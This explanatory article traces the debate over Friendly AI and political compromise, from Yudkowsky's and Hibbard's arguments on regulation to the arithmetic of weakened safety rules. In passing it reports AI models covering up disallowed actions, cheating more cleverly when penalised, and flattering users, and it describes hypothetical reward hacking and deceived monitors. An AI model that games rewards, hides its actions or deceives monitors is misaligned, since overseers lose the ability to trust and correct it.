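# Friendly AI and political compromise

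## What do "Friendly AI" and "political compromise" mean?

Friendly AI is a term from 2001 for an advanced artificial intelligence whose own goals are benevolent towards people and stay benevolent as it improves itself. A political compromise is an agreement in which each side accepts less than it thinks right to get a decision. The two are connected because governments may have to write rules for advanced AI, and democratic governments mostly write rules by bargaining. Some people who worry about AI expect bargaining to ruin safety measures, while others expect that no safety measure will ever become binding without it.

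### Friendly AI

The term "Friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length design study from the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns behaviour and does not require human-like feelings of friendship or any other particular inner design. It also rules out solutions that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because they fail once the AI becomes clever enough.

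The restriction comes from an engineer's idea of caution. A cautious forecaster of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious builder of the bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it in fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to think like the builder. They should assume that an AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or hours (a "hard takeoff"), that nobody could forcibly restrain it afterwards, and that the first version must contain no error that people cannot recover from. Yudkowsky also thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, which matters for politics because legislatures correct their mistakes by amending laws, and that takes time.

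The study divides the work into content, acquisition and structure. Content means getting the AI to make a given decision correctly. Acquisition means getting it to learn what the correct decisions are. Structure means getting it to want to learn them. Yudkowsky thought only this last part was unique to Friendly AI, since any useful AI has to acquire knowledge and skills. Even a long list of good rules is little help without a sound structure, which makes a programmer's mistake about content a small risk because the AI can find and fix it.

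Yudkowsky therefore argued that an AI must want to be benevolent. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. People who picture the AI as a captive add safeguards against events that would happen only long after the system had started to go wrong. And if an AI can rewrite its own code, its makers cannot rely on features imposed from outside; they need features that the AI would restore if someone deleted them. Yudkowsky compared the AI to a person who decides to cross a street and does not worry about carrying out that decision by paving the street over. Such perverse readings arise when one mind gives orders to another, so the aim was an AI that would form the wish itself. This argument did not rule out safeguards. An AI that shared its makers' purpose would help install them, in case a hardware fault or programming error changed it into something it would itself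 regard as unfriendly.

### From Friendly AI to alignment

Few researchers still use the term "Friendly AI". A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, traces its replacement, "alignment", to the phrase "the value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Yudkowsky took up "alignment" in 2015, the researcher Paul Christiano used it in 2016, and a website for the field, the Alignment Forum, launched in July 2018.

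Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or the public intend. The older term, Friendly AI, is close in meaning but excludes a system that is perfectly aligned with a maker who intends harm. The difference matters in politics because people may well bargain over whose intentions count.

Nobody yet has a dependable method for achieving either. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that alignment is not solved and that developers cannot guarantee their systems will always behave as intended. Testing cannot provide that guarantee, because nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company relies on proxies. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) mentions concrete failures by Anthropic's Claude and other systems: cyber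 exploits against real people and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Christiano argued in lectures in November (*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026) that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic took a milder view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" and worried mainly about later ones. That may still describe how models behave on an ordinary day. But on 30 November 2026 Anthropic put off training its latest model by at least six weeks, partly to improve alignment, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, so at least one developer now treats alignment as a current problem.

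### What counts as a compromise

*Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson urge compromise in U.S. politics* (2012), an excerpt from the two political theorists' book *The Spirit of Compromise*, defines a classic compromise as an agreement in which every side sacrifices something to improve on the status quo as it sees it, and opponents' will partly determines what each side sacrifices. Its model case is the American Tax Reform Act of 1986. Democrats got rid of loopholes for special interests and the wealthy but had to accept a cut in the top income tax rate from 50 to 28 per cent, which went against their belief in progressive taxation. Republicans got the lower rates but had to give up some $30 billion a year in deductions, so that the wealthy would pay a larger share of income tax than before. The law fell well short of both parties' principles, but most people thought it considerably better than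 the tax code it replaced.

Avishai Margalit (2006), in *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, wants a fuller notion of compromise than agreement. In Genesis, Abraham buys a burial place from Ephron. Suppose the site is worth 450 silver shekels to Abraham and 200 to Ephron. Any price in between leaves both better off, which is all that bargaining theory requires of a deal. At the biblical price of 400, Ephron gains 200 shekels and Abraham gains 50. If Abraham had paid 450, they would still have had a deal, but few people would call it a compromise, because only Abraham would have conceded anything. For Margalit, a clear case of compromise breaks a deadlock through concessions on both sides, without one side coercing the other, and expresses some recognition of the other side's point of view.

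Margalit thinks people are ambivalent about compromise because they hold two pictures of politics at once. In the economic picture, everything has a substitute, so everything can be traded. The religious picture treats some things as holy, so that even bargaining over them is a betrayal. Arguments about AI safety draw on both. Trading a testing requirement for a later start date is ordinary work for a legislator, but it can look like sacrilege to someone who thinks human survival depends on the requirement.

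Consensus differs from compromise in that it ends the disagreement. Gutmann and Thompson use "consensus" only for agreements that rest on shared values, whereas the terms of a classic compromise reflect the continuing conflict. They also warn that shared values give little guidance on specifics. Legislators agreed that the tax system should be fairer and that more people should be able to afford health care, but this barely helped them decide which provisions to enact. Agreement that AI should be safe is likely to be about as little help in choosing specific AI policies.

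Issue trading, also called logrolling, is a bargain in which each side yields on the issue it cares about less. Suppose one senator wants outside audits of AI companies and another wants money for a bridge. If each votes for the other's measure, the audit rule passes intact, which appeals to anyone who fears that a diluted safety rule is useless. But Gutmann and Thompson complain that logrolling typically means more public spending, and that special interests win at the public's expense. They also think legislatures seldom have the chance to make deals in which nobody loses, like the one between two sisters who quarrel over an orange until they find that one wants the juice and the other the peel.

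Margalit argues that nobody should make a rotten compromise, meaning one that establishes or maintains a political order in which systematic cruelty and humiliation are permanent features. The people who suffer are usually not parties to it. Margalit's extended example is the acceptance of slavery in the US Constitution, which protected the import of slaves until 1808. In the lectures, Margalit treats the case as close, depending largely on whether the framers believed in good faith that the union would end slavery within a generation. In a later talk, *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, Margalit (2009) is harsher, calling slavery a cockroach in the soup rather than a fly in the ointment. The one exception Margalit allows in the lectures is a rotten compromise that prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation.

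Margalit told the same audience that rotten compromises are a tiny subset of political compromises. Many others are merely shabby, which is bad but not so bad that they must always be avoided. A watered-down AI law would normally be shabby rather than rotten, so its opponents cannot dismiss it on principle and have to show that it does harm or blocks something better.

### Why a law usually costs a compromise

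A veto point is a stage in lawmaking where one person or body can stop a proposal. An American federal bill normally has to get past committees, both chambers of Congress and the president. In the Senate, a minority can also block most bills with a filibuster, which keeps debate open unless sixty of the hundred senators vote to end it.

For example, suppose a law could require audits of AI companies at any strength from 0, the status quo, to 10. The House of Representatives wants 10 and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The senator with the deciding vote wants 4 and dislikes a rule more the further it is from 4 in either direction. That senator prefers any rule below 8 to no rule, so the House can get almost 8. Now add a president who wants 2 and can veto the law. The president prefers no rule to one above 4, so the House can now get just under 4 at most. In this set-up, adding a veto point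 can weaken the rule but never strengthen it. The president would accept a stronger rule, however, if an accident made having no rule look worse than it had before.

Real legislatures are messier, but the health-care reform of 2010 went much the same way. President Obama's party, the Democrats, controlled both chambers. The House passed its bill by five votes in November 2009, and the Senate passed a significantly different one on Christmas Eve. While the leaders were trying to merge the two, the Democrats lost a special election in Massachusetts, and with it their filibuster-proof majority in the Senate. They had to divide the reform into separate bills and use reconciliation, a budget procedure that a minority cannot filibuster. The result was less comprehensive than any of the original proposals. Nearly all of this bargaining took place inside one party, and Gutmann and Thompson point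 out that it was almost as hard as bargaining with the opposition.

### What the bargaining is about

The claim that compromise and AI safety conflict changes its meaning with the thing on the table.

A political compromise may be about the technical design of the AI: how the system learns, what it pursues, and how people can correct it. This raises an engineering problem, because the parts of a design depend on one another and a mixture of two sound designs may be worse than either. Margalit tells a tall story about Levi Eshkol, an Israeli prime minister known for relentless compromising, who was asked whether he wanted tea or coffee and answered "Half and half." In 2001 Yudkowsky objected that Congress would enforce whatever guidelines seemed most plausible to it, which is largely an objection to bargaining over design. The objection is strong to the extent that politicians try to write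 designs.

Bargaining over an AI's values is difficult for a different reason, because the people involved may want incompatible things. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about this in 2001, and called the part of morality that humans argue about "the icing on the cake". The study gives the example of a planet where Dexters and Sinisters fight in the legislature over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions want fewer accidents, so a Friendly AI could settle the matter by finding out which side is safer. Some human quarrels are like this, but others resemble Margalit's disputes over holy land, which better information would not resolve. With such disputes, it is unclear whether any single set of values could be both coherent and acceptable to people who disagree. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), tried to solve this problem without bargaining.

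The rules that bind developers are the most ordinary of the three. They determine which companies a law covers, what those companies must test and publish, who checks their work, and how large the fines are. Legislators routinely compromise on dates and sums of money, and they can do so without settling what goodness is or how to build a mind. The objection to compromise here is that bargaining makes the rules too weak or too late to change what developers do. That is a factual claim about particular laws, and it may be true of some but not others. Someone could consistently hold that Congress should never vote on a training method but should vote on audits soon.

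For each of these, the question is whether bargaining makes a safe outcome more or less likely than the available alternatives. An advocate's ideal bill is one of those alternatives only if it has some way past the veto points. The realistic ones include having no law, relying on companies to restrain themselves, leaving officials to act on their own authority, and holding out for a better deal later. Gutmann and Thompson count the results of inaction as part of the status quo, and give the example of the 2011 fight over the US debt limit, when a refusal to compromise would not have left the economy as it was. AI development also continues during a legislative deadlock. A law with half of what safety advocates asked for could be much better than three more years with nothing, or it could be worse if it persuaded legislators that they had dealt with the problem.

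## Who first argued that politics would spoil Friendly AI, and who disagreed?

The argument that politics would spoil Friendly AI is as old as the term. In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that Congress should not enact even the study's recommendations, and predicted that any AI regulations it did adopt would be "completely unworkable". Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who had written a book on super-intelligent machines, answered in May 2003 that unsafe AI was certain without democratic regulation. The two argued by email for three weeks.

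### The 2001 case against regulation

Yudkowsky worried that a legislature or committee would enforce whatever seemed most plausible to it. He allowed that Congress might one day understand the theory very well, but wanted to see that happen before anyone made plans that relied on it. He thought a review board of distinguished scientists would not be much better. It would do some good if even one of the leading projects understood safety less well than the board did, but it would also impose its ideas on every project that understood safety better. He preferred to trust the researchers. That choice is less obvious than the chapter suggests, because he also believed that one badly made AI could kill everyone. If so, it may be worth hampering nine good projects to stop one bad one.

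The plausible rules would also be restraints. Nearly all the discussion Yudkowsky had seen was about restraining AIs, often with something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Every proposal for a compulsory design feature made the feature "unbreakable", "absolute" or "nonremovable", and people find absolutes reassuring. But Yudkowsky's design depended on the AI being able to rewrite itself, and on it treating its programmers' statements about right and wrong as evidence so that it could correct their mistakes. A legislator who pictures the AI as a captive trying to escape would see both features as loopholes, and a law that closed them would remove the protection Yudkowsky cared about most.

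Yudkowsky also thought politics would slow work on the theory. He expected to improve on *Creating Friendly AI*, and thought that giving any one theory official status would replace the free exchange of ideas with a contest for influence. His later change of mind supports this argument. By June 2006, when he sent Hibbard the email *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he no longer espoused the study's ideas and wanted anyone who quoted them to say so. If Congress had enacted the 2001 design, the law would have been based on ideas he gave up within about five years.

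Yudkowsky did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and that a court could objectively check. A nanotechnology guideline might require a self-replicating device to encrypt its blueprint, so that any copying error scrambles it, and an inspector can fairly easily see whether a device does this. An inspector could also check, with more trouble, that an AI contained certain structures. But nobody could check whether the programmers had avoided rationalising when they explained their moral beliefs to it. Yudkowsky compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, in separate parts that people can understand and change one at a time. Programmers who understood the idea would try to do this without the law, and the others would write code that only looked modular.

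This is probably true, but it sets a demanding standard. Laws about car brakes do not guarantee safe driving, and people seldom object to them for that reason. A rule that only lowered the chance of disaster could be worth having, unless it did damage elsewhere or safety turned out to be all or nothing.

Yudkowsky saw little need for such a rule because he expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle Friendliness well. This argument is the weakest part of the case, and the same chapter contains reasons to doubt it. Yudkowsky pictured the intelligence needed to build an AI as a line that sinks as computers get faster, with the existing projects as a row of peaks beneath it. AI arrives when the line touches the highest peak. If that happens early, the builders will be brilliant. But faster computers do not make Friendliness easier,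 so people who cannot make an AI Friendly will eventually be able to build an AI. If funding then matters more than intelligence, safety depends on how many researchers have heard of a workable theory and accepted it.

Yudkowsky's argument about competition had the same weakness. He estimated that Friendliness would take at most a tenth as much programming work as the rest of the AI, so careful projects would lose little time to careless ones. With vast computing power, this would no longer hold, and a project that "cheated" would finish first. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity might survive ten first-rank competitors, but not a hundred. This is the usual argument for a binding rule, since each competitor gains by skipping a precaution that all of them need.

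Yudkowsky did not draw that conclusion, partly because he thought a ban would be even worse than regulation. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had proposed in *Wired* in 2000 that people "relinquish" the most dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky answered that humanity lacked the unity to do it. Improving computers would bring AI within reach of non-compliant countries, then of factions, and eventually of a lone hacker in a basement. A partial ban would drive every project out of public view and put people less likely to care about Friendliness in the lead. Yudkowsky preferred what the chapter calls selective support, which means speeding up the technology you favor. Its great attraction was that supporters could start to do some good without first reaching a threshold of political power.

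### Hibbard's critique

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (SIAI was the Singularity Institute), disputed the claim about bright researchers. Hibbard argued that researchers would have the breakthrough ideas but would not own the machines. They would publish their ideas, sell them or produce them for an employer, and a government might seize them, as Hibbard said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on "the $5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", and those organisations would decide what the AIs valued. Companies would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power.

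Hibbard argued that only a strong public movement, acting through elected government, could force such organisations to protect everyone's interests. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules, which he compared to those that stop powerful organisations from selling dangerous cars, polluting the environment and abusing citizens. He thought the institute's guidelines could not replace this regulation because they left programmers or the AI to define words such as "valid" and "good", so a company could adopt them and define "good" to suit itself.

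Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Yudkowsky, 2003), whose central claim was that "there is nothing to fight over." He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would also know how to give it a set that fairly represented humanity, and he found it hard to believe that a person with that much understanding would use it for something "small and mean". Anyone without that understanding would get an AI that did something other than what they intended, so he thought people who fought over an AI's values were fighting over who got to commit suicide. Yudkowsky agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but his reason was that they might let people produce AI by brute force without knowing what they were doing.

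The second half of this argument is serious, because a company that wants an AI to maximise profit does have to solve the same technical problem as one that wants it to be kind. The first half is a guess about character, since understanding how minds work doesn't obviously stop a person from being greedy or from working for someone who is. The brute-force point is also hard to reconcile with the argument of 2001, because if money can replace understanding, the leading project need not have the brightest people.

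Yudkowsky also listed and rejected six assumptions that Hibbard's politics seemed to need. Among them were that an AI is a tool which amplifies its users' short-term goals, that everyone's AI will improve at roughly the same rate, and that government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. In an answer of 11 May 2003, Hibbard disowned several of them, including any suggestion that safe AI would be easy, but defended the one about government workers. Hibbard argued that officials already regulated the design and operation of nuclear plants, and that unless officials under democratic control did the same for AI, "unsafe AI is a sure thing". Hibbard added that Americans had democratically decided to stop building new nuclear plants because they doubted that nuclear energy was safe. This suggests that voters can halt a technology that worries them, but Yudkowsky feared they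 would worry about the wrong things.

### The draft regulation

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity if a government tried to enforce it. Yudkowsky said no previous supporter of AI regulation had met this challenge. Hibbard used "singularity" to mean the time when intelligence rises very quickly to very high levels. Hibbard's draft of 29 May 2003 was a real attempt to meet the challenge, though Hibbard admitted to having no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement.

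Hibbard's one-sentence rule says that any artifact that learns, and that can perform at least 10^15 mathematical operations per second, must have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value, meaning the thing it learns to increase. Experts in human behaviour would train an algorithm to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Hibbard chose the number to exclude machines significantly more intelligent than people while still allowing work such as weather prediction. Harmless learning programs that needed more power could apply for an exemption, and courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

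Hibbard offered two ways to enforce it. The stricter option would allow only the government to develop learning machines above the limit, in a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The looser option would allow licensed private projects, but they would have to convince inspectors embedded in their design teams that their designs complied. The national academies of science and engineering would oversee the reviews in either case.

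Enforcement would rely mainly on hardware, because only a few factories make chips. If the limit were 10^15 operations per second, it would take a thousand chips running at 10^12 to reach it. Hibbard therefore proposed that every chip faster than about 10^12 operations per second should detect when it was part of a large cluster working on one problem, and should stop working unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Alternatively, only inspected computing centres could buy such chips. Police would recruit informers among illegal AI designers, who would be as prone to feuds and bribes as other outlaws. Treaties would prohibit military use of learning machines above the limit and set up a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

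The number is now out of date. A single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so the rule as written would now cover one chip. Hibbard foresaw this sort of problem and listed some "wild cards", such as a project that could reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second. Any computing threshold has this weakness, including the ones in today's AI laws. Hibbard's enforcement plan remains much more relevant. Yudkowsky has publicly proposed an international halt since 2023, and the version in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) would collect the specialised chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision, which is close to what Hibbard suggested in 2003.

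### Tiny mannequins

Yudkowsky replied to the draft within hours and attacked the definition of happiness. He said an AI could satisfy it with a euphoria drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" (quoted in Hibbard's message of 30 May 2003). Worse, he argued, the AI would appear to work properly until it was powerful enough to replace people with mannequins, or until it calculated that it could win the resulting fight.

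The two had already argued over happiness as a goal in a December 2002 exchange, *Re: FAI and SSSM*, and they still disagreed in 2006. That year Yudkowsky explained the mechanism more fully, using smiley faces instead of mannequins. In his scenario, people train a system on examples of smiling and unsmiling humans. Early on, the system cannot fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, so its training never covers that case or teaches it that such faces do not count. Once it is superintelligent it can make them, and a vast number of tiny smiles then outweighs any number of human frowns. It might well see that people did not mean this, but its training gave it no reason to care.

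Hibbard thought the objection described a stupid machine, and that an intelligent one would build a model of the world in which human happiness went with family life, food, freedom and friends, much as a baby begins with warmth and milk and ends up loving its mother. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, also complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general way of separating an AI's motives from its means, with one particular algorithm. But a better model of the world does not by itself change what a system is trying to increase, and Hibbard eventually accepted a version of the problem. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, conceded that an AI rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify them to be easier to satisfy, and called this an example of a general problem that the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had already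 described. Hibbard still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, but called it moot.

A mild real case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, so the company released it. Because of the other changes, the ratings may not be the only cause, but the case is still a fair illustration of what can happen when people reward a machine for signs of human approval. The mistake was also reversible, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update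 three days after releasing it.

Hibbard's best reply to the mannequin objection was that Yudkowsky could raise it against any goal defined by things a machine can observe. The institute avoided the objection by leaving its own goal undefined, which gave a designer with bad motives as much freedom as they wanted. This was the same problem as in 2001. An inspector could check Hibbard's standard, but it was not sufficient for safety, and nobody could have checked a standard that was. The objection undermines only the part of the draft that tells an AI what to value, though. The licences, inspectors and chip controls could all remain without that part, and Yudkowsky's 2003 reply contains no comparable argument against them.

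### "Known bugs" and consent

In the same reply, dated 29 May 2003, Yudkowsky turned from happiness to Congress. He wrote that "Democracy has known bugs" and called Hibbard's draft an example of how those bugs would kill people. He argued that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. People who believed that voters had given them special authority would, he thought, lack the humility to face a problem that good intentions do not make any easier.

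Hibbard heard contempt for ordinary people in this. In a note added to the original critique, he compared the institute's supporters to the Marxists of the 1960s and 1970s, who had also claimed to act for humanity. There was certainly some contempt on the mailing list. Samantha Atkins (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, wrote that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map, and that the masses did not deserve Hibbard's faith. Yudkowsky made a different and better complaint, about overconfidence in people who hold power, which would apply to a board of professors too.

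*Creating Friendly AI* argues against regulators, in effect, that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" seldom works well as a social process. The same objection applies to a private group that intends to build the first superintelligence, since it is also asking for a good deal of power over others. Yudkowsky answered in 2001 that the programmers would not keep that power, because a mature Friendly AI would give their morality no more weight than anyone else's. This addresses the fear that the programmers would rule the world, but not whether anyone else agreed to the experiment.

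The last part of Hibbard's draft was about consent. Hibbard wrote that people resist changes that others force on them, and that if we respect people enough to want a safe singularity for them, we should respect them enough to ask. Hibbard argued that some wealthy and powerful institution would create the singularity, and that the AI would reflect that institution's values. The only such institution Hibbard thought worth trusting was a democratic government under pressure from an aggressive public movement. This argument did not depend on showing that voters understand AI.

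Hibbard (2006) pressed the point again in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, objecting that a conference on the subject had no speaker in favour of regulation. The same day, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the institute meant to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react. If not, Hibbard asked, who except a government would enforce its design? The 2001 chapter implies that the answer is persuasion, which is convincing only if the last unpersuaded project does not matter.

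### How fast would AI arrive?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the same mailing list, thought the two sides were imagining different futures. In a message of 23 May, which Hibbard quoted in his reply of 26 May 2003, Goertzel distinguished two groups. One thought a hard takeoff was reasonably likely, after some radical insight into AI design. The other expected a soft takeoff, in which AI would arrive gradually, with time for regulation and careful peer review. Goertzel thought much of what the institute said was more relevant to a hard takeoff, and that Hibbard was exploring the safeguards a soft one would allow.

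Each side had more or less conceded this. Yudkowsky had written that the AI to worry about did not include programs that had major social effects and belonged to powerful organisations but could not rapidly improve themselves, and that disputes over such programs might be ordinary politics. Hibbard wrote that if the singularity came too quickly for governments to act, it would be too late for regulation, so there was no need to worry about it.

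Hibbard expected intelligent machines to be decades away, and the singularity to come years or decades after that. He saw no current research making real progress on connecting words to sensory experience, so that a machine would know what a horse looks and smells like. Even an intelligent machine would need long experience to develop good judgement. Hibbard therefore thought that regulating AI research in 2003 would be "counter-productive". He wanted regulation to wait until machines began to surprise people, when a public brought up on science fiction would become frightened and politicians would respond. So neither of them wanted Congress to regulate the AI research of the day.

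The slow timetable also helped Hibbard answer the claim that rules only hold back the people who obey them. Outlaw projects would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government could spend on the scale of the American federal budget, then about $2.3 trillion. Hibbard had a weaker answer for countries that refused to regulate, calling them "a disturbing problem" and hoping that democracies would spread, cooperate and build AI first.

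Goertzel's diagnosis explains much of the quarrel, but the two sides would still disagree on some points even if they agreed about speed. A slow takeoff gives inspectors more time, but they would still lack a test for good values. And a government can pass a law before a fast takeoff as well as after a slow one, so a limit on chips might matter most to someone who expects no warning. Goertzel's own forecast was a "semi-hard takeoff", which gave neither side much reassurance. Seven years later, Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, rejected the premises of the institute's argument, including the premise that any advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably lead to a hard takeoff.

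### The 2012 dialogue

Hibbard continued to accuse the institute of neglecting politics, and in 2005 he made the same criticism of its newer theory, coherent extrapolated volition. By 2012 the institute had a new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, who was more receptive. In their dialogue on artificial general intelligence, *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), the two agree that advanced AI is likely this century and could be disastrous. Hibbard ranks the political problem above the technical one. He thinks the greater danger is an AI that knows exactly what its wealthy and powerful masters want and dominates everyone else on their behalf. Muehlhauser calls both problems very hard and is unsure which is harder.

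Hibbard and Muehlhauser disagree about whether an AI clever enough to threaten humanity would also learn what people value. Hibbard thinks it would, and adds that nearly everyone regards human extinction as about the worst possible outcome, so any reasonable summary of human values would rule it out. Muehlhauser replies that an AI could learn human values without being motivated to serve them. People also don't agree on what counts as a human, what counts as a value, or how to combine different people's values. Hibbard admits he has no proof that the technical problem can be solved, and attributes their disagreement to intuition.

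Hibbard's more telling argument is that making AI safe requires politics even if the technical problem is by far the harder one. Muehlhauser wanted the world to speed up safety research and slow down research that makes AI more capable, and Hibbard pointed out that doing this globally would take an intense political effort. If researchers did discover how to build safe AI, somebody would still have to make everyone else build it that way.

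Muehlhauser doubted that the public could make wise decisions about something so complicated, though he thought well-educated experts might do just as badly. Hibbard agreed that the lack of wisdom was frustrating, but cited the successes of the environmental, consumer safety, civil rights and arms control movements. Hibbard advocated regulation but thought slowing AI down was impossible, because businesses, armies, politicians and doctors all wanted what AI could do. Muehlhauser thought it very difficult, but suggested persuading a few key researchers to stop, or getting governments to treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though that might start an arms race.

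### Which predictions came true

Yudkowsky was right that computing power would let people build AIs they did not understand. Developers now write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody can read the result. Events have not supported the claim that bright researchers at the forefront of the field would keep AI safe, and in 2026 Yudkowsky wrote that AI companies' founders and investors had been selected for being blind to the difficulties. The prediction that Congress would impose something like Asimov's laws remains untested, because Congress has not tried to prescribe an AI's goals.

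Hibbard was right that the most powerful AIs would belong to wealthy organisations with enormous computers. Hibbard's prediction that the dangerous AIs would be those that could form close personal relations with huge numbers of people looks at least half right, since OpenAI was surprised in 2025 by how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Hibbard was also right that the public would have some warning, because AI has so far improved over years and in plain view. But in *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) called Ray Kurzweil's forecast of intelligent machines in about 30 years overly optimistic, and by 2026 that judgement looked too cautious.

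Yudkowsky has revised his opinion of politicians too. People proposing a national ban on new data centres asked him for comments, and he replied that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added a ban on exporting data-centre chips to countries without similar rules. Yudkowsky was amazed, and conceded that politicians are sometimes much more sensible than "angry libertarian literature" had suggested.

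## Can a safety requirement be met halfway?

Politicians have to bargain, and people who bargain over a number often settle near the middle. This works well enough for tax rates but badly for a sea wall, because a two-metre wall costs a lot of money and still lets a four-metre flood into the town. Safety measures like the wall are threshold requirements, which give little or no protection until they reach a certain strength. If rules for advanced AI are threshold requirements, legislators could compromise in good faith and leave the public no safer than before.

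### Splitting the difference

Suppose a rule's strength, s, ranges from 0 (no rule) to 1 (everything the safety advocates want). The rule works only if s reaches a threshold T. Industry proposes 0, the advocates propose 1, and they settle at 0.5.

Suppose an audit rule must have a strength of at least T, on a scale from 0 to 1, to keep a dangerous system from being released, and the parties settle on 0.5. If T is 0.8, developers pay for half-strength audits and the dangerous system comes out anyway. But if nobody knows T, and it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the settlement gives a 50 per cent chance of safety. Each extra tenth of strength adds ten percentage points, so the parties can bargain over the rule much as they would over money. The rule will still either work or fail, but a half-strength rule is worth having when T is unknown.

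The value of a half-strength law depends on how low the safety threshold, T, might be. If T is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.6 to 1, the chance of safety is zero until the rule reaches 0.6, then rises by 25 percentage points for each further tenth. An advocate who believes this should give up a great deal to move the rule from 0.5 to 0.7, but nothing to move it from 0.2 to 0.5. Two people can therefore agree that safety has a threshold and still disagree about a half-strength law, because one of them thinks the threshold might be low. Yudkowsky's 2001 demand for an AI with no irrecoverable errors implies a high threshold.

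The 50 per cent figure is an illustration, not a neutral estimate, because regulatory strength has no natural unit. Half strength could mean that auditors visit half as often, or that they visit just as often but read half the files, and T can't be uniformly distributed on every such scale. Someone who calls a bill "half of what we need" has usually guessed about T without noticing.

It also matters whether one failure would be final. Suppose ten developers each build a system, and the threshold at which a rule makes each system safe is independent of the others and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A half-strength rule makes five of the ten safe on average. If an unsafe system causes fraud or shuts down a hospital's computers, the rule has halved the damage, which is a good result for a compromise. But if any one unsafe system could kill everyone, all ten have to be safe, and the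 chance of that is 1 in 1,024. At strength 0.9 the chance is about 35 per cent. People who fear extinction can therefore reasonably dismiss the same law that people who worry about ordinary accidents can reasonably welcome.

### Safeguards that depend on one another

A law usually has several provisions, and some of them are useless alone. A testing law can stop a dangerous model only if the law covers the developer, the tests bring out the dangerous behaviour, the company reports the results honestly, an official understands them, and the official has the power to stop the model. If each of these conditions independently has a 0.9 probability of being met, the probability that all five are met is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. If bargaining lowers one of the probabilities to 0.5, perhaps by letting the official only write a letter, the total falls to about 0.33.

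Cutting everything slightly does about as much harm. If all five probabilities fall from 0.9 to 0.8, their product is again 0.33. This is awkward for legislators, because small cuts everywhere look moderate and no single cut would make the news.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to build a good law piece by piece. If each of the five safeguards works half the time, the chain holds about 3 per cent of the time. Raising one safeguard to 90 per cent brings this to less than 6 per cent, but the same improvement adds 26 percentage points when the other four already work 90 per cent of the time. The early steps can therefore look like failures even if they are necessary.

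Some safeguards, though, can substitute for one another. If any one of five safeguards is enough to prevent a disaster and each works with probability 0.9, all five fail together once in 100,000 times. Weakening one to 0.5 raises this to once in 20,000. Negotiators can therefore give up most of one such safeguard without adding much risk, provided the safeguards are independent. They may not be, because an AI that can deceive one monitor may well be able to deceive the others.

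In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general result about partial reform, the theory of the second best. They showed that when an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for being as efficient as possible, meeting all the others is generally not the best policy. The textbook case is a monopolist whose factory pollutes a river. A monopolist produces too little, to keep the price up, while a polluter produces too much, because other people bear part of the cost. These effects partly cancel, so breaking up the monopoly without doing anything about the pollution could leave people worse off.

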